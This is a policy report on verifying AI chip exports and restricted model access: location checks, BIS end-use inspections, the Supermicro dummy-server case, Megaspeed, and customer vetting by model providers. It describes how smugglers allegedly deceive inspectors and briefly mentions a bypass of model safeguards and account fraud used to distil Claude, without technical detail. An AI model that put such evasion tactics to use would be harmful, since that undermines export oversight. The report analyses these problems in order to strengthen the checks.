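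Alpay and Alpay also fingerprint chips by measuring delays in their memory, and argue that this prevents anyone from using a nearby computer to make a distant chip appear local. In the B200 test, though, the network devices timed a connection to the host machine, and a separate program took the fingerprint. A host machine in the right city could therefore have passed the timing check while a chip elsewhere passed the fingerprint check.

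### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built a version of the delay check. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it before release as an optional update that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips, the generation after the applicant's H200s, and was exploring support for older ones. It announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, and by May 2026 any customer could get it free, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

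On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about a third of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips diverted to China in 2025, and so far most of the covered chips belong to companies that chose to install the software.

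The software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, which cites TechCrunch. An auditor can use it to confirm that the chips an operator reports are real and in the right country. To notice missing chips, the auditor also needs a list of the chips that should be there, such as the supplier's sales records. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize operators that ignore it.

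Reports the same day said that servers with Blackwell chips had turned up in Shanghai. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. If a compulsory check had required that customer's chips to reply to a landmark server every month, late or missing replies would probably have alerted BIS much sooner.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some kind of location check compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether they have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to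 tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed that defense bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act might not lead to signal-delay checks. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a mechanism and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted regular statements from American companies that they still controlled their chips. The Malaysian applicant might therefore have to connect its chips to landmark servers, or only let auditors in from time to time.

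The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, says Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. The claim that the requirements may be infeasible is hard to accept now that Nvidia requires some customers to use its own version. The objection that they are untested is stronger, at least for owners who are trying to cheat.

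Cost is unlikely to prevent the use of remote checks. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives higher estimates of up to $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

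The deadline could be harder to meet. Avellar and Grunewald think a regulator could introduce the method in about a year, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

### Video tours and satellite images

An auditor can also look at the data center over a live video link. Avellar and Grunewald describe one version with fixed cameras that show the hall continuously, and another with an employee carrying a camera where the auditor directs. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, show a serial number or hold up a code. Unexpected requests matter because software can now generate a convincing fake video feed in real time.

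Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key and placing each fixed camera in view of another, which would record any tampering. The equipment may be hard to buy. They found one commercial camera that seemed suitable but couldn't confirm that it records the time and its location in the footage. A recorded location would be weak evidence if it came from GPS.

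A replica server with a copied label looks the same on video as a real one, and such dummies have fooled inspectors in person. To guard against this, an auditor could have the employee unplug a server on camera. If the chips supposedly inside it stop replying to the landmark server at that moment, they are probably in that server. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and physical inspections as highly effective, though these ratings are their own judgment, not test results.

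Satellite images need no cooperation from the applicant. They can show whether the building exists, whether it has a substation and enough cooling equipment, and whether construction matches the schedule in the application, but not what is inside. Thermal images can in principle distinguish a working data center from an empty one, but this would be difficult for the applicant's because the thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites record squares about 100 meters across, and a 5-megawatt hall might fit inside one. Even a sharper image would not show which kind of chip was producing the heat.

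### Records of power and use

When the applicant starts renting out its chips, its computers will record which customer has which chips and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies use such records to report each customer's total computing twice a year:

computing done = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A customer that used 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 10^24 operations. An operator that can't measure the share of peak speed has to assume it, which makes the estimate uncertain. If the customer achieved only 20 percent, the true total would be half the estimate.

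The November rule's threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, so the allocation records matter more than the total. But these records can mislead if a customer divides its order among operators. A Chinese company that rented 500 H200s from each of three operators would have 23.7 million TPP, yet each operator would see only 7.9 million. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information to detect split orders, as banks do to detect fraud.

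The applicant keeps the allocation records and could alter them, but power readings offer a partial check. The servers holding 1,000 H200s draw about 1.25 megawatts at full load. If the records showed those chips idle for a week while the electricity company's meter showed no fall in consumption, the auditor would have a reason to ask who was using them. Monthly bills probably wouldn't reveal such a short discrepancy, so the auditor would need hourly readings.

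### What customers run on rented chips

The checks described so far don't show what program a customer ran. Under the most ambitious proposals, inspectors would examine the work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, devices that would record random samples of the data going into and out of the chips. An inspector could then rerun part of the declared work on trusted chips and see whether the results matched.

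Tapping each chip's connections would reveal the most, but those connections carry terabytes per second through proprietary technology, often inside the same sealed package as the chip. Taps between servers are more practical, though they miss what happens inside each server. To rerun the workload, the inspector would also need the customer's code and some of its data. Governments might accept that under a treaty, but a company renting chips for its own business could usually refuse and find another supplier.

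This kind of check could eventually help with the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, where BIS currently has to rely largely on what exporters report. For now, an operator can learn what its customers are doing mainly from its usage records and the customers' own statements, and finding out what a finished model can do requires testing it.

### Checks before the main shipment

The techniques differ in how much they can contribute before the applicant has any chips.

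| Technique | Use before the chips arrive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Timing replies from a test computer in the building | In use in Nvidia's software; the Chip Security Act could make it compulsory |
| Attestation | Recording each chip's identity before it leaves the supplier | Available on recent Nvidia data center chips |
| Video tour | Seeing the hall, power supply and cooling | Proposed for chip exports; similar methods exist in other fields |
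| Satellite and thermal images | Seeing the building and its outdoor equipment | Available commercially |
| Power and usage records | Confirming that the building has enough power | Operators keep records; regular audits are a proposal |
| Network taps and reruns | None | Proposal only |

A regulator can avoid much of this problem with a trial installation. BIS could license 400 of the applicant's 4,000 chips, have them reply to landmark servers for two or three months and release the rest if they passed. If the applicant diverted all 400, the loss would be 6.3 million TPP, about half of what the November rule lets a restricted company rent without a license. A patient smuggler would wait until the other 3,600 arrived before diverting any. BIS could release the chips in several batches, each only if the chips in all earlier batches were still replying, but it would lose that leverage after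 the last batch.

License conditions can extend the checks beyond the final shipment. They might require the applicant to keep its chips connected to landmark servers, save usage records and report any move in advance. They would also need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply, since Avellar and Grunewald point out that the delay method can't follow chips in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers often divert chips on the way, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A chip that had not replied within, say, 60 days of export would then prompt an inquiry without anyone having tracked its journey.

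Avellar and Grunewald suggest another condition that doesn't depend on networks. BIS would pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If 200 of the applicant's 4,000 chips were missing, a request for 20 would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centers already replace about nine in every 2,000 chips each year because of faults, according to one study Avellar and Grunewald cite, so removing a few more should be manageable. Embassy staff would have to learn to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers.

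### Objections to remote checks

The privacy objection is much stronger for some techniques than others. A delay check reveals a chip's approximate location, which the applicant has already told BIS, but not what the chip is computing. Usage records reveal how much computing each customer buys, which competitors would like to know. Network taps could expose customers' code and data. Regulators could limit the harm by having an independent auditor examine these records and report only violations.

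Security is a more serious concern for the delay check. It adds software to the chip and requires the owner to let outside signals through the data center's defenses, and attackers could exploit a flaw in either. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies there are any. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation. That addresses the fear that Washington could use the law to switch off a customer's chips, but not the risk of badly written software.

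Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before going online. A Malaysian company planning its purchases for the next five years could reasonably take that into account, even if the present bill forbids nothing it wants to do.

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) calls for a defense bill that protects American technology without harming the AI chip industry. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would help the industry, because BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. Nvidia, which has more to lose than a campaign group if customers leave, now requires some customers to use its own location software.

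## On-site inspection: procedure, coverage and known deceptions

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act as the committee wrote it, the Commerce Department could accept periodic visits instead of location software. BIS already makes such visits, called end-use checks, for all kinds of controlled goods. A pre-license check tests whether the buyer is what it claims to be, and a post-shipment verification tests whether the goods are where they should be. An officer who visited the Malaysian applicant today could see the building, the power supply and the staff, but there would be no H200s to count until BIS had approved the sale.

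### From selection to rating

An end-use check begins with export compliance specialists at BIS searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky transactions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined BIS's checks on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, describes the next steps. Once BIS approves a target, the specialists try to get documents such as the license, invoice and air waybill from the exporter, so that the visiting officer knows what should be there.

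The company usually learns of the visit from a letter. Diaz Trade Law, a firm that advises exporters, says the letter comes from the US embassy or consulate or, in some countries, from the host government. The letter names the sales in question and asks the company to set an early date. A dishonest company therefore knows in advance which goods the officer will ask about and has some influence over the date.

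Export control officers, who are BIS employees posted abroad, make most of the visits. BIS also sends teams of special agents from the United States, called Sentinel teams. According to BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015), these teams assess buyers named in pending license applications and trace goods that have already shipped.

The officer asks to meet someone who understands the whole business and someone who knows the particular transactions. At the Malaysian applicant, these might be the chief executive and the data center manager. If the chief executive describes a hall full of paying customers and the manager can't name any, the officer has found a discrepancy that the application wouldn't have revealed.

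Inspectors then examine records, including air waybills, invoices and customs declarations. US regulations require foreign recipients of controlled goods to produce these records and let BIS copy them. An applicant that has never received such goods may not have that duty yet, but BIS can refuse the license if the applicant won't cooperate.

Finally, the officer asks to see the goods or evidence of what became of them. Accepting evidence in place of the goods weakens the inspection, because a buyer that claims to have resold its servers can offer an invoice, leaving the officer to check documents again.

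The officer writes a report and recommends one of three ratings. A specialist enters the results in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the goods as the license and regulations allow | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Add the company to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
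| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Add the company to the watch list and consider it for the public Unverified List |

A company may be "unverified" because it refused entry, or because the officer couldn't find it or learn where the goods went. Diaz Trade Law warns that a company can end up with the same result as a smuggler because a receptionist failed to pass on the embassy's letter. This is harsh on honest companies, but BIS can't tell them from smugglers until it gets inside.

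### When a government blocks the visit

BIS officers have no police powers abroad. They need the company to let them in and the host government to cooperate, so they arrange visits with the US embassy and local officials.

China has been the most difficult case. Former BIS officials accuse its commerce ministry of long obstructing the checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). In October 2022, BIS introduced a rule that penalizes companies in two steps when such obstruction occurs.

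BIS can put a company on the Unverified List when it can't complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. Exporters then can't use license exceptions for that company. Before exporting goods that need no license, they must get the company's signed statement confirming its identity and agreeing to future checks. If the host government is preventing the check and BIS still can't complete it 60 days after the listing, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the Entity List.

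For the Malaysian applicant, the first step would change little, because its H200s need a license anyway and BIS could refuse one. The Unverified List is a greater threat to a company that buys ordinary American components that need no license, because being listed would add paperwork to every order.

The rule can punish a company that would have let the officer in. The case for it is that the goods are equally unverified whoever blocked the visit, and that companies about to lose their supplies will press their government to cooperate. Some evidence supports the second argument. In December 2022 Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, described the ministry as "more forthcoming", but added that BIS had seen such changes of attitude before. BIS targeted 62 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification in fiscal 2022, 238 in fiscal 2023, which began the same month as the rule, and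 174 in fiscal 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). These figures don't separate mainland China from Hong Kong or show how many visits the ministry refused, so the rule may explain only part of the rise.

BIS can also act against a company that admits the officer but then misleads them. In September 2025 it put an Indian company, AR Sales Pvt Ltd, on the Entity List for diverting or trying to divert goods to Russia. It also accused the company of evasive or misleading behavior that prevented end-use checks or "made the EUCs inaccurate".

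### Eleven officers

BIS has eleven positions for export control officers abroad. Beijing and Frankfurt have two each, and Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki have one each. The officers cover regions, so the officer in Singapore would probably handle a visit to the Malaysian applicant.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its officers abroad made about 88 percent of them. If all eleven of those officers' positions were filled all year, each officer made about 147 checks, or roughly three a week. That may be enough time to look at a machine tool and its paperwork, but hardly enough to examine 500 servers. BIS reports that it has greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026.

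Only 54 of the 1,840 were pre-license checks. BIS handles about 30,500 license applications a year, so it makes roughly one such visit for every 560 applications and decides nearly all of them from documents. It has good reason to prefer visits after shipment, when the officer can count the goods, but those visits come too late to prevent a diversion that has already happened.

Post-shipment checks are also rare. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS targeted 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong out of 9.35 million exports, about one in 14,600. BIS has no reason to inspect most of those exports, so the ratio greatly understates the chance that an officer will visit a buyer of AI chips. BIS has not published a figure for chips alone.

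### What the Inspector General found

With so few visits, much depends on choosing the right ones. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported in May 2026 that none of the specialists had done a risk assessment of their region to guide their choices. Most of those interviewed didn't know about BIS's targeting guidelines or didn't use them. One looked at shipments up to a year old, while another went back five years. The specialists searched millions of shipping records with manual queries and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. The Inspector General's office had also criticized BIS's selection methods in 2020.

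In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS officers made 676 checks that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The unfavorable rate, about 6 percent, is not a reliable estimate of how common diversion was. Specialists tried to choose risky shipments, which would raise the rate, but BIS would rate a successfully staged visit as favorable, which would lower it.

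The auditors also examined 157 case files, and 111 of them lacked shipping records or other evidence from the visit. Specialists later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't find even the officer's report. Supervisors were therefore sometimes rating visits without having seen the photographs. Missing photographs are a particular problem with staged visits, because a serial number that looks ordinary on the day may turn out months later to belong to a server in Shanghai, and nobody can make that comparison if the photograph isn't in the file.

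BIS's follow-up was weaker than its rules suggest. Of the 94 unverified checks, only eight led to a listing on the public Unverified List. BIS doesn't require a listing every time, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated the companies in 19 other cases. In one of these, the company had ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but the specialist never nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover. Staff also left 15 companies off the internal watch list, added 19 only after the auditors asked, and took nearly two years to add one.

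A second audit, published in June, found that 99 of the 642 checks in China and Hong Kong had stayed open in BIS's system for months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. The goods involved were worth only $1.75 million in total, so the loss to security may have been small, but BIS's managers didn't know about the missed visits until the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General told them. Most of the other 76 had taken place but had not been rated. Because of the delay, BIS had not opened investigative leads for five checks or put the Chinese companies in 13 checks on the watch list.

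BIS accepted both June recommendations and four of the six from May. It plans to replace the case system, which can't flag overdue visits.

### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Supermicro sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to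 China. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly diverted this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, putting holds on shipments and beginning audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of helping Company-1 control what auditors could see, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors also allege that an auditor who should have been at one inspection was off site, entertaining himself.

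The defendants and their associates allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers, which were nonworking replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some of these stood in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. In December, before a Commerce Department post-shipment verification, Sun and a broker allegedly unboxed some of the same dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them as they used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked everything.

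Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim the officer was fooled. Prosecutors filed the charges three months later.

The warehouse alone should have been a warning. AI servers lose value quickly as newer chips appear, so a company that buys billions of dollars' worth normally wants to install them at once. If Company-1 had enough data center space, as its leases supposedly showed, it had little reason to keep the machines in boxes. It would have struggled to satisfy a visitor who asked to see them running.

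If the allegations are true, the audits may also have done harm. A compliance department has good reason to hold a shipment when the order looks too large for the buyer. If an auditor then reports that all the earlier servers are in the warehouse, that reason largely disappears, so a staged visit can be worse than no visit.

Checking transactions on paper had not exposed the alleged scheme either. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes a 2024 inquiry in which a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion, although the dates in the court records suggest the smuggling was already under way. In August 2026, after a second inquiry, the company announced that its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It also dismissed some employees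 for breaking company policies.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, so no jury has yet heard the evidence about the dummy servers.

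### The Megaspeed case

If Company-1's dummies were as prosecutors describe, a closer look would have exposed them as fakes. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, is a harder case because the public evidence from visits and the evidence from records support different conclusions.

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on November 16, gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

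| Evidence | What is publicly known | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by Nvidia | Megaspeed says they found no evidence of violations | Which sites Nvidia visited and how many chips it counted |
| BIS visit, June 2025 | Megaspeed says the same; the two departments confirm the visit but give no result | What the agents saw |
| Nvidia's sales records | BIS requested them in May 2025 | The number of chips sold |
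| Trade records | Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 | Where that hardware is now |

The import figure comes from Bloomberg, as cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. If an eight-chip server cost about $300,000, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 15,000 servers, 30 times the number the Malaysian applicant wants. An officer couldn't count that many in a day even if they were all in one building. BIS made its June visit with Singaporean officials, so it presumably took place in Singapore, but several of Megaspeed's subsidiaries are in Malaysia and Thailand. "No evidence of violations" could therefore mean that every chip was in place, or only that the agents found nothing wrong at the site they visited.

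To settle the question, investigators would need to compare how many chips suppliers sold to Megaspeed, how many its affiliates imported and how many are in its data centers. Only the imports have a public estimate, and it is in dollars. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm, which it says will make a full inventory of its chips. That would give the number in the data centers, but the firm works for Megaspeed, so the result would be much more convincing if someone independent confirmed that it matched Nvidia's records.

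Even a perfect count of the chips wouldn't show who was using them. Megaspeed could have all its servers in Malaysia and still rent every one to Chinese companies, an arrangement BIS had long treated as outside its rules.

The visit may have been more useful for showing who ran the company. Business filings list two Singapore citizens as Megaspeed's only officers, and The Straits Times reports that Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023. But in June 2025 the agents interviewed her as chief executive. The company says she left that August. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect her of being a Chinese spy, which China calls groundless. A seller that had checked only the filings might not have known to ask about her.

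On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List with six other companies, including its parent Swiftdata and subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. Another was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian subsidiaries. The listing took effect that day, before its formal publication on November 25, and BIS will review any license application with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

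Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips. BIS didn't have to prove that they had done so. When the two departments issued their joint statement a week earlier, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS responds that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

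Seventeen months passed between the BIS visit and the listing. Senator Pete Ricketts has demanded an explanation for the delay, and Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by the end of June 2025, but its "no sell" list is internal. A server maker that checked the Entity List in early November 2026 would still not have found Megaspeed on it.

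### Making a visit harder to stage

The deception alleged in the Supermicro case required time to prepare and a visitor who would accept boxes and stickers as proof. Shorter notice would reduce the preparation time. BIS could require the applicant, as a license condition, to admit officers within 24 hours, and the supplier could include the same requirement in its sales contract. Diaz Trade Law already advises exporters to make cooperation with end-use checks a contractual obligation. The Malaysian government might still insist on more than 24 hours' notice.

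Short notice would probably not have been enough to catch Company-1, which allegedly had its dummy servers ready four months before the Commerce inspection. It would work better against an operator that had to borrow real servers from another company for the day.

The officer should also decide which servers to examine, choosing them at random from the supplier's list of serial numbers. If the officer chose from the machines on display, the sample would never include missing servers. Suppose 100 of the applicant's 500 servers were dummies. A random sample of ten would include at least one dummy about 90 percent of the time. If the applicant chose the ten, they could all be genuine.

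Picking a dummy server to inspect helps only if the officer recognizes it as a dummy. Stickers are not reliable evidence, since they can be moved with a hair dryer. Turning the server on is a much better test, because the replicas in the Supermicro case allegedly didn't work. But a warehouse may lack the power to run even a few AI servers, and an honest buyer may have machines in boxes because its building isn't finished. BIS could handle both problems by rating boxed servers as unverified and returning within, say, 90 days to see them running.

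A more careful smuggler could put a cheap computer inside each replica so that the lights came on and the fans turned. The officer would then need to read each chip's identity from the running machine and match it with the manufacturer's records, using attestation where the chip supports it. The officer should do this with BIS's own equipment, since the applicant's staff could make their own screen display any number. Disconnecting the server from the network first would prevent it from passing the officer's queries to a real chip in another country.

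Recording chip identities would also prevent double counting. If the applicant owned 2,000 chips but claimed to have 2,000 in Kuala Lumpur and 2,000 more in Johor, it could truck the same servers from one site to the other between visits. An officer who only counted racks would find the expected number at both sites, but one who compared the chip identities recorded at each site would see that they were the same chips.

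These tests depend on an inspector who wants to find problems, and the allegations about the "friendly" auditor show how a seller's own checks can fail. Suppliers could bar their sales staff from helping to choose the auditor, or BIS could choose one from an approved list and have the supplier pay. Two inspectors would be harder for the host to distract or bribe than one. They should also send their photographs and chip readings straight to BIS's central file, so that someone who wasn't there can check them later.

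The trial installation of 400 chips would let BIS run most of these tests before approving the main sale. Once the applicant had its 50 servers running, the officer would choose ten of them and check their 80 chips against Nvidia's records. This might take a day or two, and the officer would have to fit it into a schedule that already includes about three visits a week.

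## Checks on foreign developers and on customers of advanced models

An officer checking the Malaysian applicant's chips can start from a list of serial numbers, but no such list exists for a company that wants to use a restricted AI model over the internet or for one that builds its own models. A company that only uses a model may have nothing on its premises worth inspecting. A developer has offices and staff, but a regulator mostly wants to know how well the developer guards its model weights and whom it works for. To find out, the regulator would have to examine the developer's code, contracts and working habits.

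### How model providers check their customers

Suppose a 30-person engineering firm in Penang wants to use a restricted model that runs on an American developer's servers. A visiting officer would see desks and laptops, which would help rule out a shell company. But anyone with the firm's password or access key could use the account from another country an hour later.

Model developers therefore do most of this checking themselves, remotely. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced organization verification for customers whose software connects to its most advanced models. Someone from the organization presents a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic has to trace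 ownership to apply that rule, and company registries have gaps.

The 90-day limit is a useful obstacle to resellers. One willing person can verify about four organizations a year, so a reseller that wanted 24,000 verified accounts would need about 6,000 people or a large supply of forged documents.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, so that they could train their own models on the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies, but it said that some services resell access to its models and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

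The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A reviewer checking them one at a time would probably have found most of them ordinary. A provider can find such a network by looking for accounts that share payment details or internet addresses, or that send nearly identical requests, but only once the accounts are in use.

Even a genuine organization may not know who is using its account. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. An operative hired this way could use a restricted model through the employer's account, and the employer would pass the checks because it is a real company with real owners.

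A developer can first release its most dangerous models to a short list of customers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic first released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to an exclusive group. It later released Fable, which has the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, to the public. A developer with a hundred customers can call each one, register every user by name and accept connections only from the customer's own network, but it could hardly do this for millions.

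### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order's voluntary framework let developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

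Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Ordinary customer checks don't collect the nationality of individual users. A provider may know that its customer is a company in Ohio without knowing which of the company's 400 engineers are Canadian.

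The government then loosened the restrictions in stages. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce sends the first letter | They need a license for either Anthropic model, and Anthropic turns both off |
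| June 26 | Commerce sends a second letter | Foreign employees of "trusted partners" and of Anthropic can use Mythos 5, but the letter doesn't mention Fable 5 |
| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Only a small group of partners, whose participation OpenAI has shared with the government, can use it |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | They no longer need a license, and Fable 5 returns worldwide on July 1 |
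| July 8 | Axios reports that the government has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI can release it generally |

According to Bove, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were trusted partners for Mythos. A Canadian employee of an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 in late June, while the firm in Penang could not, no matter how thorough its documents were. The government vetted employers and left them to vouch for their staff, the arrangement that the North Korean workers exploited.

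### What the government has not disclosed

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license, and did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often sent such letters about chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad.

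It also wasn't clear which changes or assurances persuaded officials to lift the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's public commitments were to let federal authorities test its models before release and to agree with other companies on how to score the severity of safeguard failures. Both concern model safety. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said that the company also promised to check foreign customers more closely.

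The executive order's voluntary framework is also secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, but two months later *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether developers may share their models with foreign governments. A foreign company can't prepare evidence for a standard it has never seen. Officials have good reason to keep secret how someone defeated a model's safeguards, but that reason doesn't apply to the standard a customer must meet.

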